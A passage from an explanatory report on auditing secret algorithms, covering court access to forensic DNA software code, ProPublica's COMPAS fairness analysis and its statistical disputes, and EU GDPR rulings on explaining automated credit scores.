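| Penalty | An automatic $1 million, and liability for all consequences of a breach | No fixed sum; each person signs an undertaking to obey the order |
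| Later work | No separate patent clause in the court's account | No work on obtaining TrueAllele patents until two years after the case ends |
| Afterwards | The company keeps the notes | Return or destroy the material within 60 days; the duty of secrecy continues |

The defence has to name each expert in advance and list his employers, clients and testimony for the past five years. The code's owner has 14 days to object. If the two sides cannot agree, the owner must prove that the risk of showing that expert the code outweighs the defence's need. The owner therefore cannot reject every competent reviewer, as it could if a contract required its consent.

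The owner must also justify what it keeps secret. The order bars it from marking everything confidential. If the defence challenges a label, the owner has a few weeks to ask the judge to uphold it, or it loses the protection.

### How the terms can defeat a review

Perlin estimated that a person reading ten lines an hour would need 17,000 hours to read TrueAllele's code, or about eight and a half years at 2,000 working hours a year. He was arguing that code review was impractical, but the judges took his estimate as evidence that letting an expert look at the code and write notes by hand was not meaningful access. An engineer who can search the code and run it on chosen samples does not have to read every line.

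Adams also said that he could not see how a suspicious line affected a result without running the program, or consult a biologist or a statistician about whether the line made sense without email. He did not think any expert would accept automatic liability for a breach. After the company softened its terms, prosecutors still wanted $3 million in insurance and the $1 million penalty, which would have applied even to negligent mistakes. The Appellate Division found no precedent for such terms. It noted that a federal court in California, which handles some of the most valuable patent cases in the world, has a model order with no financial penalty. A judge can punish a breach as contempt of court instead.

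Similar problems can remain after a court orders disclosure. According to The Markup, the defence teams in *Pickett* and *Ellis* at first faced a read-only iPad, pen and paper, and had to push for a copy they could run and test. The *Pickett* order requires a format that experts can review and search, but does not mention running the code.

The protective order's limits on use are more serious for people outside the case. Experts may use the code only for that case, and may not put protected material in the public record without the owner's permission or a court order. A reviewer who finds a fault that affects hundreds of other defendants may be unable to tell them what it is. However, anyone may ask the judge to modify the order, and such a change allowed the public to see FST.

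No comparable publication followed the TrueAllele orders. The company's list for *Pickett* ends with a motion for leave to appeal on 22 March 2021 and includes no findings from a review. Forensic Magazine's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable* states that Cybergenetics had let defence experts review its code before a later federal case, but gives no result. The public record therefore shows that the company was willing to allow a review, but not whether the code passed.

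### The Houston teachers

*Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston ISD* (2017) was a civil case about teacher scores that the Houston school district used in deciding whom to dismiss. The district bought the scores from the software company SAS, which calculated them from the growth in students' test results and treated the method as a trade secret. The district conceded that a teacher could not reproduce her own score from the information she received, and it did not audit the scores itself. Even if it found an error in one teacher's score, correcting it would have meant rerunning the analysis, which could change everyone else's.

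The federal judge refused to throw out the teachers' claim that being unable to check their scores denied them due process. His ruling depended on whether teachers could check the scores, so they did not have to prove a fault in the code. He reasoned that SAS could keep its code secret, but that a public employer might have to stop using secret code to dismiss people. The case settled later that year, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they could not verify.

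This remedy avoids the dispute over terms of inspection. It also puts pressure on the customer, which can demand a more open product or buy another one. In a criminal case, the equivalent is to exclude the evidence when the vendor refuses access. Prosecutors would then have a reason to settle questions of access before they buy the software, although excluding reliable evidence may let a guilty person go free.

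### Rulings and proposals to 2026

Recent rulings have mostly favoured the vendors. In March 2025, the judge in *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro* (Lemieux, 2025) admitted STRmix evidence in a quadruple murder case after twelve days of testimony and argument. Heimdahl and Adams testified for the defence. The judge observed that the defence's computer scientists called a comprehensive review essential, but that none had completed one for the hearing. They had read the supporting documents, found them lacking and stopped there. *Pickett* gives defendants a way to get code, but this helps them little unless someone has the time and money to complete the review.

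In Georgia, Judge Sarah Wall ruled that TrueAllele's code was material to the defence of Royheem Deeds, who faced a possible death sentence. Her subpoena had to go through a court in Pennsylvania, where the vendor, Cybergenetics, is based, and that court quashed it. Wall held that Georgia's prosecutors had no duty to produce the code because they did not have it. In February 2026 she admitted the TrueAllele evidence in *Order on Defense Motion #123* (Wall, 2026), noting that the state no longer sought the death penalty and that the program could be validated without the code. A vendor can thus avoid disclosure by being in another state, unless the judge is willing to exclude its results.

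The next month, in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, a federal appeals court upheld the use of TrueAllele in an opinion by Circuit Judge Bove (2026). According to the National Law Review, the defendant argued that he needed the code to test the program himself, but the court considered the existing independent testing sufficient. FindLaw describes a record of dozens of validation studies and a very low false positive rate. The same court hears appeals from federal judges in Pittsburgh, so lawyers there will probably find it harder to get an order like the one in *Ellis*. New Jersey's state courts can still apply *Pickett*.

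Cybergenetics claims in *Appellate Decisions* (2026) that more than fifty rulings have admitted TrueAllele as reliable and that nine appeals have upheld such rulings. The tally omits *Pickett*, which concerned access rather than admission. The tally shows that judges trust the program, but it is weaker evidence that the code is sound, because many of them relied on the same studies and on each other's rulings.

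Representative Mark Takano has proposed a more direct solution in Congress. His Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act, introduced in 2019, 2021 and 2024, would stop vendors from using trade secrecy to withhold evidence from criminal defendants, and would require a federal agency to set testing standards for forensic software. None of the three bills became law.

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires an expert's testimony to come from reliable methods, reliably applied, but it does not clearly cover a computer's output offered through a technician who only ran the program. Proposed Rule 707 would hold that output to the same standard. The federal judges' advisory committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The department thought Rule 702 already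 covered such evidence. Other critics feared that Rule 707 would catch routine material such as surveillance footage, or that poorer litigants could not afford the experts it would require.

When the committee met again in May 2026, it did not recommend adopting the rule. Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) sets out a revised draft that covers only artificial intelligence, requires advance notice to the other side and normally requires an expert to explain how the system produced its result. In exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, and some commenters had suggested unbiased validation tests. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* notes that the committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 to consider whether the rule was needed.

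Even if the rule takes effect, it will not settle the dispute over source code, because it gives no one a right to inspect a program and applies only when no expert testifies. Perlin testified in *Pickett*, so the rule would not have applied to TrueAllele there.

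## COMPAS: testing a secret score from its outputs

In 2016, the year Eric Loomis lost his appeal in Wisconsin, ProPublica tested COMPAS without seeing its formula, which its maker, Northpointe (now equivant), kept secret. ProPublica's journalists could not submit invented defendants, so they had less than black-box access. They used the scores of thousands of real people and public records of who was later arrested again. Researchers have reused those data ever since, and have learned much more about the performance of COMPAS than about how it calculates scores.

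### ProPublica's test

Florida's open-records laws made the test possible. As ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains, the Broward County sheriff's office released the scores of all 18,610 people assessed there in 2013 and 2014. The county used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial, so the journalists kept only the 11,757 people assessed at that stage. They matched these people by name and date of birth with about 80,000 criminal records. They then checked a random sample of 400 cases and found that 3.75% were matched incorrectly.

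Northpointe labels COMPAS scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica treated medium and high scores as predictions of reoffending, because Northpointe's user guide says that supervision agencies take more interest in them. It counted people as reoffenders if they were arrested again within two years, excluding traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. Because the two-year period also came from the guide, it was harder for Northpointe to object that ProPublica had tested the score against the wrong outcome.

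ProPublica had two full years of records for 7,214 people. These are the results for the Black and white defendants among them:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
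| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |

The false positive rate is the share of people who did not reoffend but had a medium or high score. The false negative rate is the share of reoffenders who had a low score. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were therefore nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have had a medium or high score. Counting only scores of 8 or more lowered the false positive rates to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, but increased the ratio between them.

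ProPublica also reported that COMPAS correctly predicted reoffending 61% of the time, meaning that 61% of the people it flagged reoffended. If correct low scores count too, COMPAS was right about 65% of the time, the figure later studies use.

### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe argued that ProPublica had chosen the wrong measure. It considered a score fair if flagged people reoffend at similar rates whatever their race. ProPublica's own table shows that 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants reoffended. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls this similarity predictive parity, and found that COMPAS had it at ProPublica's cut-off and at higher ones. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder in a journal published by the federal courts, concluded that ProPublica had failed to show racial bias.

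ProPublica and Northpointe divided the number of wrongly flagged defendants by different totals. ProPublica divided the 805 wrongly flagged Black defendants by the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend, which gives 45%. In Northpointe's measure, the total is the 2,174 Black defendants who were flagged, which gives 37%. For white defendants the results are 23% and 41%, so by Northpointe's measure a flag was slightly more often wrong for white people.

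A judge has reason to prefer Northpointe's measure because she must interpret the score before anyone knows who will reoffend. ProPublica's measure gives the chance that someone who will never offend again is flagged anyway, so a defendant in that position has reason to prefer it.

### Why both findings can be true

Chouldechova proved that no imperfect score can meet both sides' definitions of fairness if the two groups reoffend at different rates. In the Broward data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended.

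Write *p* for the share of a group who reoffend, PPV (positive predictive value) for the share of flagged people who reoffend, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. The result follows from counting people:

1. In a group of *N* people, *pN* reoffend, and the score correctly flags *p*(1 − FNR)*N* of them.
2. Those people make up a share PPV of everyone flagged, so for each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones.
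3. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrong flags.
4. Dividing that number by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate.

*N* cancels, which leaves

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Now take two invented groups of 600 people. In both, 60% of flagged people reoffend and the score misses 35% of reoffenders.

| | Group A (*p* = 0.5) | Group B (*p* = 0.4) |
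|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 300 | 240 |
| Reoffend and flagged | 195 | 156 |
| Do not reoffend but flagged | 130 | 104 |
| Do not reoffend | 300 | 360 |
| False positive rate | 130/300 = 43% | 104/360 = 29% |

The score misses 35% of reoffenders in each group, and 60% of the people it flags in each group reoffend, yet the false positive rates are 14 points apart. To lower group A's false positive rate to 29% while keeping PPV at 60%, the score would have to miss 57% of that group's reoffenders.

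This explains only part of the gap in Broward County, because COMPAS also missed a much larger share of white reoffenders than of Black ones. If it had missed 28% of reoffenders in both groups, and PPV for white defendants had still been 59%, their false positive rate under the formula would have been 32% rather than 23%.

The identity holds for any score, secret or public, so reading Northpointe's code would not have settled which measure of fairness to use. The code also would not show whether the reoffending rates are distorted. ProPublica and Northpointe both used arrests to measure reoffending, and if police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, the data will overstate the difference in reoffending between the groups.

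Chouldechova adds that the harm depends on what officials do with a high score. A false positive harms a defendant if it keeps him in jail, but it may benefit him if officials use the score to decide who gets help.

### Matching COMPAS with two facts

Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College asked whether COMPAS predicted better than ordinary people. They recruited participants online and showed them short descriptions of real Broward defendants, each giving seven facts such as age, sex and criminal record. According to Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), the participants' pooled answers were right for 67% of the defendants and COMPAS for 65.2%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

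The two researchers then built their own model, which used only a defendant's age and number of previous convictions. It also reached 67%, according to Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018).

The participants' mistakes also differed by race. Among defendants who did not reoffend, they wrongly predicted reoffending for 37.1% of Black defendants and 27.2% of white defendants, compared with 40.4% and 25.4% for COMPAS, according to PBS's *Criminal Sentencing Algorithm No More Accurate Than Random People on the Internet*. The descriptions did not mention race, so a gap like this can arise from age and criminal record alone, even if a formula has no hidden racial factor.

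The company, equivant, replied in its *Official Response to Science Advances*, named after the journal that published the study. It said the researchers were wrong to describe COMPAS as using 137 inputs, because the risk assessment used only six and most of the rest served to identify a person's needs. It suspected that the researchers had developed and tested their two-factor model on the same data, which can make a model look more accurate than it is. It also took the similar accuracy of COMPAS and the two-factor model as confirmation that COMPAS worked well.

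The first objection is fair, although outsiders couldn't be expected to know how many inputs a secret formula has. The second is weaker, because a model with two inputs is unlikely to overfit thousands of records. Both sides can be right about the third, since COMPAS may predict about as well as other tools of its kind and a county could still get the same accuracy from a very simple rule.

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* and got nearly the same result, with people right 64% of the time and COMPAS 65%. But people did worse than the algorithms on three other sets of cases. In one set, the task was to predict arrests for violent crime, and only 11% of defendants were later arrested for one. COMPAS was right 89% of the time, the same score as predicting that nobody would be arrested. People were right 83% of the time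 if they learned after each guess whether it was correct, and 60% if they did not. Scientific American reported that researchers from the earlier study contested the new results.

These experiments weaken the claim that untrained people can replace a risk score, but not the claim that a simple public formula can. Lin and colleagues fitted their own model to the same few facts the participants saw, and it did at least as well as COMPAS on both sets of Broward cases.

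### Reconstructing the formula

Northpointe disclosed some of the ingredients. ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, the main news story, says that the company described the basics of its formula, including education and employment, but called the specific calculations proprietary. Its guide for users also contained an equation for the violence score:

score = −*w*₁ × age − *w*₂ × age at first arrest + *w*₃ × history of violence + *w*₄ × education and work + *w*₅ × history of noncompliance

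The guide did not give the weights, written here as *w*₁ to *w*₅. The last three items are subscales, each combining answers to several questions.

In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) tested this equation against the Broward scores. They used the raw scores, which the program calculates before converting them to the 1-to-10 scale. Only the two age terms can lower a raw score, so the lowest score at any age should belong to someone with no criminal history whose first arrest was the current one. If the equation is right, those lowest scores should decrease in a straight line as age increases.

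They fell along a curve. Each additional year of age lowers the general reoffending score by an estimated 0.056 up to about age 33, by 0.032 from then to 50, and by 0.021 after that. The estimated drop in the violence score is 0.205 a year up to about age 22 and only 0.025 a year after 48. This matters to a judge who considers youth a reason for leniency, because a defendant's youth may account for much of a high score.

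Northpointe's researchers replied that the equation was a "clearly informal description" for practitioners, and that explaining how the variables were transformed was beyond the guide's scope. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, took this to mean that their conjecture about age was probably correct. If so, outsiders found that the user guide was misleading by using only the guide and the model's outputs.

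The researchers had less success with criminal history. The first paper found that criminal history had a surprisingly weak effect on the scores. Northpointe replied that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas the researchers had counted charges. When they switched to arrests, a somewhat clearer pattern appeared, so their earlier result may have come partly from their data rather than from the formula. That one sentence from the company improved the analysis more than flexible machine-learning models had. They could go no further because they still had none of the answers to the 22 questions about education, work and drug use.

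"The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction" also disputes ProPublica's finding that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white ones to get a medium or high score, after adjusting for age, sex, prior crimes and later reoffending. It objects that ProPublica assumed a straight-line effect of age. ProPublica's published model actually sorted people into those under 25, those over 45 and those in between. The objection still has force, because the model puts a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old in the same group, while on the reconstructed curve the 26-year-old scores about 0.74 higher if the two are otherwise identical. If the Black defendants in that group were younger on average than the white ones, the model would attribute some of the effect of age to race.

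After subtracting their own estimate of the age effect, Rudin and colleagues found that knowing a defendant's race hardly helped to predict the rest of the score. They hypothesised that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history, but only Northpointe could confirm this. The finding doesn't change the false positive rates that ProPublica calculated. A formula can ignore race and still produce unequal errors, and they showed that a model based on age alone is as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure.

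### One wrong answer on a form

Statistics about thousands of people are of little use to someone whose own score is wrong. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York State, was denied parole in 2016 despite a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation. Wexler blamed a high COMPAS score in a New York Times opinion article, which the AI Incident Database reproduces. Her *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017) reports that a prison employee had wrongly ticked "yes" instead of "no" on one question.

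Rodríguez could see the mistaken answer on the form but not its weight, so he could not tell whether it had affected his score. One way to find out is to compare scores with a prisoner whose answers differ only on that question. The auditor in the first section ran the same test on the invented lender, but she could make up applicants, while a prisoner has to find real people. Washington Monthly says Rodríguez showed that the error was significant, but Rudin and colleagues write that he could not demonstrate its effect on his score and so could not get the decision changed.

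Such mistakes may be common. If staff enter 1% of answers wrongly, and errors are independent, about 75% of forms with 137 questions contain at least one error. Most of those errors would not affect the risk scores. According to Rudin and colleagues, the violence score uses at most 26 of the questions, so about 23% of violence scores would be based on at least one wrong answer.

ProPublica's test could not identify these cases. Some of the 805 Black defendants wrongly flagged may have been victims of a clerical error, but the table would look the same either way. Rudin and colleagues found it easier to suspect errors that made a score too low. For example, one man with a record of cocaine trafficking and aggravated battery had the lowest possible score. They thought someone had probably entered his history wrongly or left it out, but they could not be sure without the formula and his answers.

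### Other places and later versions

The Broward results cover one county in 2013 and 2014. COMPAS converts its raw scores to the 1-to-10 scale by comparing people with a local population, so the same raw score may become a 4 in one place and a 6 in another. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, a 2026 New Mexico study of how well the program predicts misconduct in jail, reports that hundreds of jurisdictions still use it. Both the study and the warnings that Wisconsin requires call for repeated checks.

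The maker can also change the formula. A large change might show up as a sudden shift in the scores, but outsiders could easily miss a small one, as happened with the hidden function in New York City's DNA program. Even if they knew of a change, they would have to wait two years for new outcomes before repeating ProPublica's test. Changes cause the same problem for outside testers of AI models, which developers update far more often.

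### Which questions needed the secret

| Audit question | What outsiders used or would need | Did it require secret material? |
|---|---|---|
| How often is the score right? | Scores and arrest records | No |
| Do its errors fall more heavily on one race? | The same, plus race | No |
| Would a simpler rule do as well? | Age, convictions and arrest records | No |
| How does age affect the score? | Raw scores and the user guide | No for an estimate, yes for confirmation |
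| Do answers about work or drug use stand in for race? | Individual answers and their weights | Yes |
| Did a wrong answer change this person's score? | The scoring program, run again with the right answer | Yes, but only someone with access has to run it |
| Has the formula changed? | A record of versions | Yes, unless the maker announces changes |

Answering the first three questions required public records, not trade secrets, and ProPublica could answer two of them because it obtained the scores under Florida law. Wisconsin could have commissioned the missing study of COMPAS on its own population without asking Northpointe for its code.

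Rodríguez needed someone to correct one answer and run the program again, which did not require giving him the formula either. Northpointe's researchers say every agency using its tools already has full access to the variables, logic and scoring processes. If that was true in New York, prison staff could have told him his corrected score without revealing any of the weights.

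## European data protection: an authority or court weighs the secret

A person in the European Union who is refused a loan or a phone contract because of an automated score can ask for an explanation. If the company says an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the secret to a data protection authority or a court. That body examines the material in private (in camera review) and decides how much the person may learn.

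Under an American protective order, a defendant's own expert sees the code. In the European procedure, the person scored and anyone she chooses might never see it. But she can complain to an authority for free and without first finding an expert.

### The 1995 directive and the SCHUFA formula

The Data Protection Directive of 1995 gave people a right to know "the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. According to its preamble, this right must not harm trade secrets, but trade secrets must not justify refusing all information. Each member state had to decide in its own law how much disclosure to require within those limits.

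On 28 January 2014 Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, ruled that the credit agency SCHUFA could keep its score formula secret. The woman who brought the case had failed to get finance for a car because SCHUFA gave out incorrect information about her. SCHUFA then sent her a credit report and a list of the data behind her score, but she wanted to know how it had used them. *Weltverbrauchertag 2014* (2014), a press release from the state data protection authority Landesbeauftragter für den Datenschutz Baden-Württemberg, reports that SCHUFA had to disclose the personal data it stored and used. It did not have to disclose the weight of each factor or the comparison groups, which are the similar people whose behaviour it uses to predict a person's own. The court held that the legislature had wanted to protect the formula.

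According to the law firm Hunton, the court reasoned that people should learn enough to change their scores, and that they therefore need to know which facts the agency considers, but not the formula. This helps an applicant with a wrong entry in her file, which was the claimant's original problem, but not someone whose data are all correct and whom the agency has put in an unsuitable comparison group.

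A paper from the Bundestag, the German parliament, criticized agencies for giving people condensed data they could not interpret and for relying on the 2014 ruling to withhold the rest. SCHUFA replied that publishing the formula would encourage fraud. According to the banking magazine Kreditwesen, it asked who would want the details except someone trying to manipulate a score. A person whom SCHUFA has misjudged might also want them. In 2025 SCHUFA announced a simpler score with twelve criteria, whose points consumers could add up themselves.

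### What the GDPR added

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive in May 2018 and applies directly in every member state. Several of its provisions bear on secret scores:

| Provision | Content |
|---|---|
| Article 22 | A company may not subject people to decisions based solely on automated processing that affect them legally or in a similarly significant way, unless a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents |
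| Articles 13 and 14 | The company must tell people about such decisions without waiting for a request |
| Article 15(1)(h) | On request, it must give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences |
| Recital 63 | Access should not harm trade secrets, but the result should not be a refusal of all information |
| Recital 71 | People should be able to get an explanation of the decision and challenge it |
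| Articles 54 and 58 | Authorities can demand all the information they need, and their staff must keep it confidential |

Recitals guide the interpretation of an EU law but are not binding on their own. Lawyers therefore argued for years over whether a person had a right to an explanation of her own case or only to a general description of the system.

Article 22 also seemed easy to avoid, because a credit agency could say that it only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision.

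### A score can itself be a decision

SCHUFA made that argument against a woman whom the court papers call OQ. After a lender refused her a loan, SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its methods, but it cited trade secrecy in refusing to list the factors and their weights. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in June 2020. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the Court's first chance to interpret Article 22.

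On 7 December 2023 the CJEU (2023) ruled that producing a score is an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was insufficient. The Court reasoned that a narrower reading would leave a gap in the law, because the agency would not have to explain a score when the bank made the decision, and the bank could not explain it because it generally did not know the logic. American banks that buy vendor models also do not know the logic.

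An agency whose scores meet this test may produce them only under one of the exceptions in Article 22, and it must give people the information described in Article 15(1)(h). The Court did not decide how much information the agency must give, or what happens when it claims the information is secret.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

The CJEU answered those questions in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman known as CK. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, then called Bisnode. Yet the information the agency later gave CK showed that her credit was very good. The agency explained only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

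CK had to go through five stages:

1. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the decision.
2. The agency challenged the order, claiming a trade secret. On 23 October 2019 a federal court found that it had broken Article 15(1)(h), or had at least failed to justify its silence.
3. That judgment became final, but the agency gave her nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided in January 2020 that the agency had already done enough.
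4. CK sued again, and Vienna's administrative court appointed an expert to work out what the agency owed her.
5. In February 2022 that court, the Verwaltungsgericht Wien (2022), referred its questions to the CJEU, which waited for the SCHUFA judgment and then ruled on 27 February 2025.

By then more than five years had passed since CK won in the federal court.

The expert thought that CK should receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which different facts earn the same value. To help her detect a false explanation, he also wanted the agency to list other people's scores, calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers. Richard de la Tour (2024), the Court's Advocate General, or independent adviser, writes in his opinion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* that the list had to cover at least 25 comparable people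 and could not be anonymous. If the formula failed to reproduce their scores, CK would know it was not the one the agency used. But the list would also give her private information about those people.

### What counts as an explanation

The CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to produce the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and she must be able to tell which of her data the agency used and how (CJEU press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The agency cannot use the complexity of its system as an excuse.

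The Court suggested telling the person how far the result would have changed with different data. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because most people could not understand either.

The invented lender from the first section, which approves anyone with 60 points, could do this easily. An applicant with five years in her job, one missed payment and an unlisted postcode scores 45. The lender could tell her that she would have been approved with no missed payment (65 points) or with ten years in the job (60 points). She would understand this better than a formula, and she could check whether she had in fact missed a payment.

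The GDPR also entitles her to a copy of the data. In the earlier example, faulty code stored a blank answer as nine missed payments. The copy should show that number, whereas an American reason notice would only name missed payments as a factor.

However, such an explanation can reveal part of the secret. The applicant can work out from the two alternative scores that a missed payment lowers the score by 20 points and a year in the job raises it by 3. A rival who collected explanations from enough refused applicants could rebuild a simple formula, but would learn much less about a complicated model.

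Richard de la Tour expected few conflicts of this kind. He thought a company need not disclose an algorithm that a person cannot understand without technical training, so most explanations would not reveal the secret. That reasoning overlooks people who can consult an expert, as Corey Pickett did in New Jersey. But Richard de la Tour also wanted the explanation to include the criteria and their weighting, and to be complete enough for the person to check that it matched the decision. The Court adopted neither requirement in those terms, which leaves room for disagreement about weights.

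It did deal with the contradiction in CK's case. If the agency had used a different profile for the phone operator, she was entitled to see it and to be told why its result differed from the one the agency had given her.

### How the weighing works

Under section 4(6) of Austria's data protection act, as translated in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, the right of access generally did not exist if it would endanger a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out such a provision. A member state cannot fix the result in advance, because the interests on each side differ from case to case. For example, a credit agency may suffer little harm from disclosing one applicant's points for "years in job" but a lot from disclosing its whole method.

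The judgment replaces the exemption with this procedure:

1. The person asks the company for the logic behind the decision.
2. If the company believes that the answer contains a trade secret or someone else's personal data, it must give the allegedly protected information to the competent authority or court.
3. The authority or court examines the information and weighs the person's interest in understanding and contesting the decision against the harm that disclosure would do.
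4. It looks for a way to inform her that does not infringe the other side's rights, such as partial disclosure.
5. It decides how much access she gets. If an authority makes that decision, either side can challenge it in court.

The second step matters most, because a company can no longer settle the matter just by claiming a trade secret. The Court's phrase "allegedly protected" also allows the authority to find that the material is not secret. American judges have often accepted such claims without examining the material.

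The commentary *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) calls the judgment a first step, because consumers still cannot get the logic directly. The Vienna court raised another difficulty in its reference. If only the authority sees the formula, CK cannot point out a mistake in it and depends on an official who knows less about her finances than she does.

When companies sue each other over stolen trade secrets, EU law lets a court restrict who sees the documents, but the restricted group must include at least one person from each side and that side's lawyers. The *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment does not require this for requests under the GDPR. A national court that wanted the requester's expert to check the formula could use a similar arrangement as a compromise, if its own procedural law allowed it.

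### Whether authorities have the staff

The authority needs staff who can understand the material. For a points formula like the invented lender's, one statistician could recalculate a score and compare it with the company's explanation. Testing a machine-learning model would require engineers who could run it on altered data, and an authority may have few of them. In 2020 the browser company Brave reported that only five of 28 national authorities had more than ten technical specialists.

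CK's case shows what can happen without that expertise. The city's enforcement office accepted an explanation that contradicted the agency's own score. The administrative court noticed the contradiction but needed an outside expert to identify the information that would resolve it. Authorities can also hire experts, but doing so for every dispute over €10 a month would be impractical.

Italy's authority, the Garante, has shown that a regulator can examine such systems if it chooses a few important ones. It inspected how two food delivery companies managed their riders and fined both in 2021. Foodinho, part of the Glovo group, received a €2.6 million fine on 10 June. Its algorithms rated riders and could shut some of them out of work, but the company had not properly explained the system or given riders a way to have a person review the result. Deliveroo's Italian company received a €2.5 million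 fine on 22 July, partly because it had not been open about how its algorithms assigned orders and shifts.

Besides requiring an explanation, the Foodinho order made the company check the accuracy and relevance of the data in its system, including customer ratings, delivery times and riders' locations, and prevent discriminatory use of ratings. A rider could not have shown from a copy of his own data that ratings treated a whole group unfairly. The Garante could require changes without publishing the algorithm. But its first order did not settle the matter, and in November 2024 it fined Foodinho another €5 million over its treatment of riders' data.

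### The Uber and Ola drivers

Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola used the right of access themselves, with support from a union and the campaign group Worker Info Exchange. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled largely in their favour in three judgments on 4 April 2023. Some of the drivers had lost their Uber accounts after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court was not convinced that they had done much more than approve the software's result. If such approval were enough, any company could avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each automated decision.

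The companies also argued that explanations would reveal trade secrets and help drivers cheat. The court considered it disproportionate to refuse explanations on those grounds, given how the decisions affected drivers' livelihoods. The drivers were asking for less than the code: they wanted the main criteria and how these counted in the decisions. A company that really feared fraud might still have good reason to withhold a specific warning sign from drivers, but under the 2025 judgment it would have to show it to the court.

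After the drivers won, Uber still failed to give two of them the required information, and in October 2023 a lower court in Amsterdam ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties.

### Austria after the judgment

Two weeks after the CJEU ruled in CK's case, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for credit agencies. It warned that a general description of scoring would probably not be enough, because an explanation had to address the individual's case. An agency that claimed secrecy would have to show the authority the material. The authority considered section 4(6) contrary to EU law and reminded agencies that they could face fines.

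It applied these standards to the credit agency KSV1870 later that year. On 17 October 2023 an energy supplier had sent a man a welcome email and, within a minute, a refusal on credit grounds. The supplier handled up to 10,000 applications a month. It referred the man to KSV1870 for any questions, and KSV1870 replied that the supplier had made the decision and that its own calculation was a trade secret. The CJEU had identified this gap in the SCHUFA case.

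The decision by the Datenschutzbehörde (2025) found that KSV1870 had made an unlawful automated decision and that both companies had failed to explain it. It gave them four weeks to tell the man:

- which of his data went into the score, and the mathematical and statistical principles behind it
- how much each input mattered and how it influenced the result
- how the score could affect whether he got, kept or lost a contract

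All of this had to be understandable to an average person. The authority also forbade KSV1870 to score him for automated decisions without his consent.

The case also shows why someone might want to know how a score was calculated. When the man threatened to sue over false or incomplete data, KSV1870 checked his score by hand and improved it, but by then he had signed a more expensive contract with another supplier.

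Austria's federal administrative court, the Bundesverwaltungsgericht, had suspended at least one other dispute with a credit agency until the CJEU ruled. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* describes a later ruling against an agency that had denied making any automated decisions.

### A narrower reading in Germany

German courts have given agencies more protection. On 24 June 2025, the appeal court OLG Nürnberg gave notice in *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025) that it intended to dismiss a man's case. The case concerned an agency that had put his chance of meeting his obligations to some lenders below 4%. He had two payment defaults and an entry in the public register of debtors.

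The court held that he had to prove that a lender had relied decisively on the score. The agency said that, for the two refusals he complained about, it had sent the bank the register entry but no score. That is a good reason to reject his claim, but the rule will also defeat people with stronger cases. Applicants seldom know how a bank reached its decision, and the court did not require the agency to help them find out, because the agency does not know either. They can ask the bank, which has its own duties under the GDPR. The Austrian customer could prove reliance more easily, because no employee could have assessed him in under a minute.

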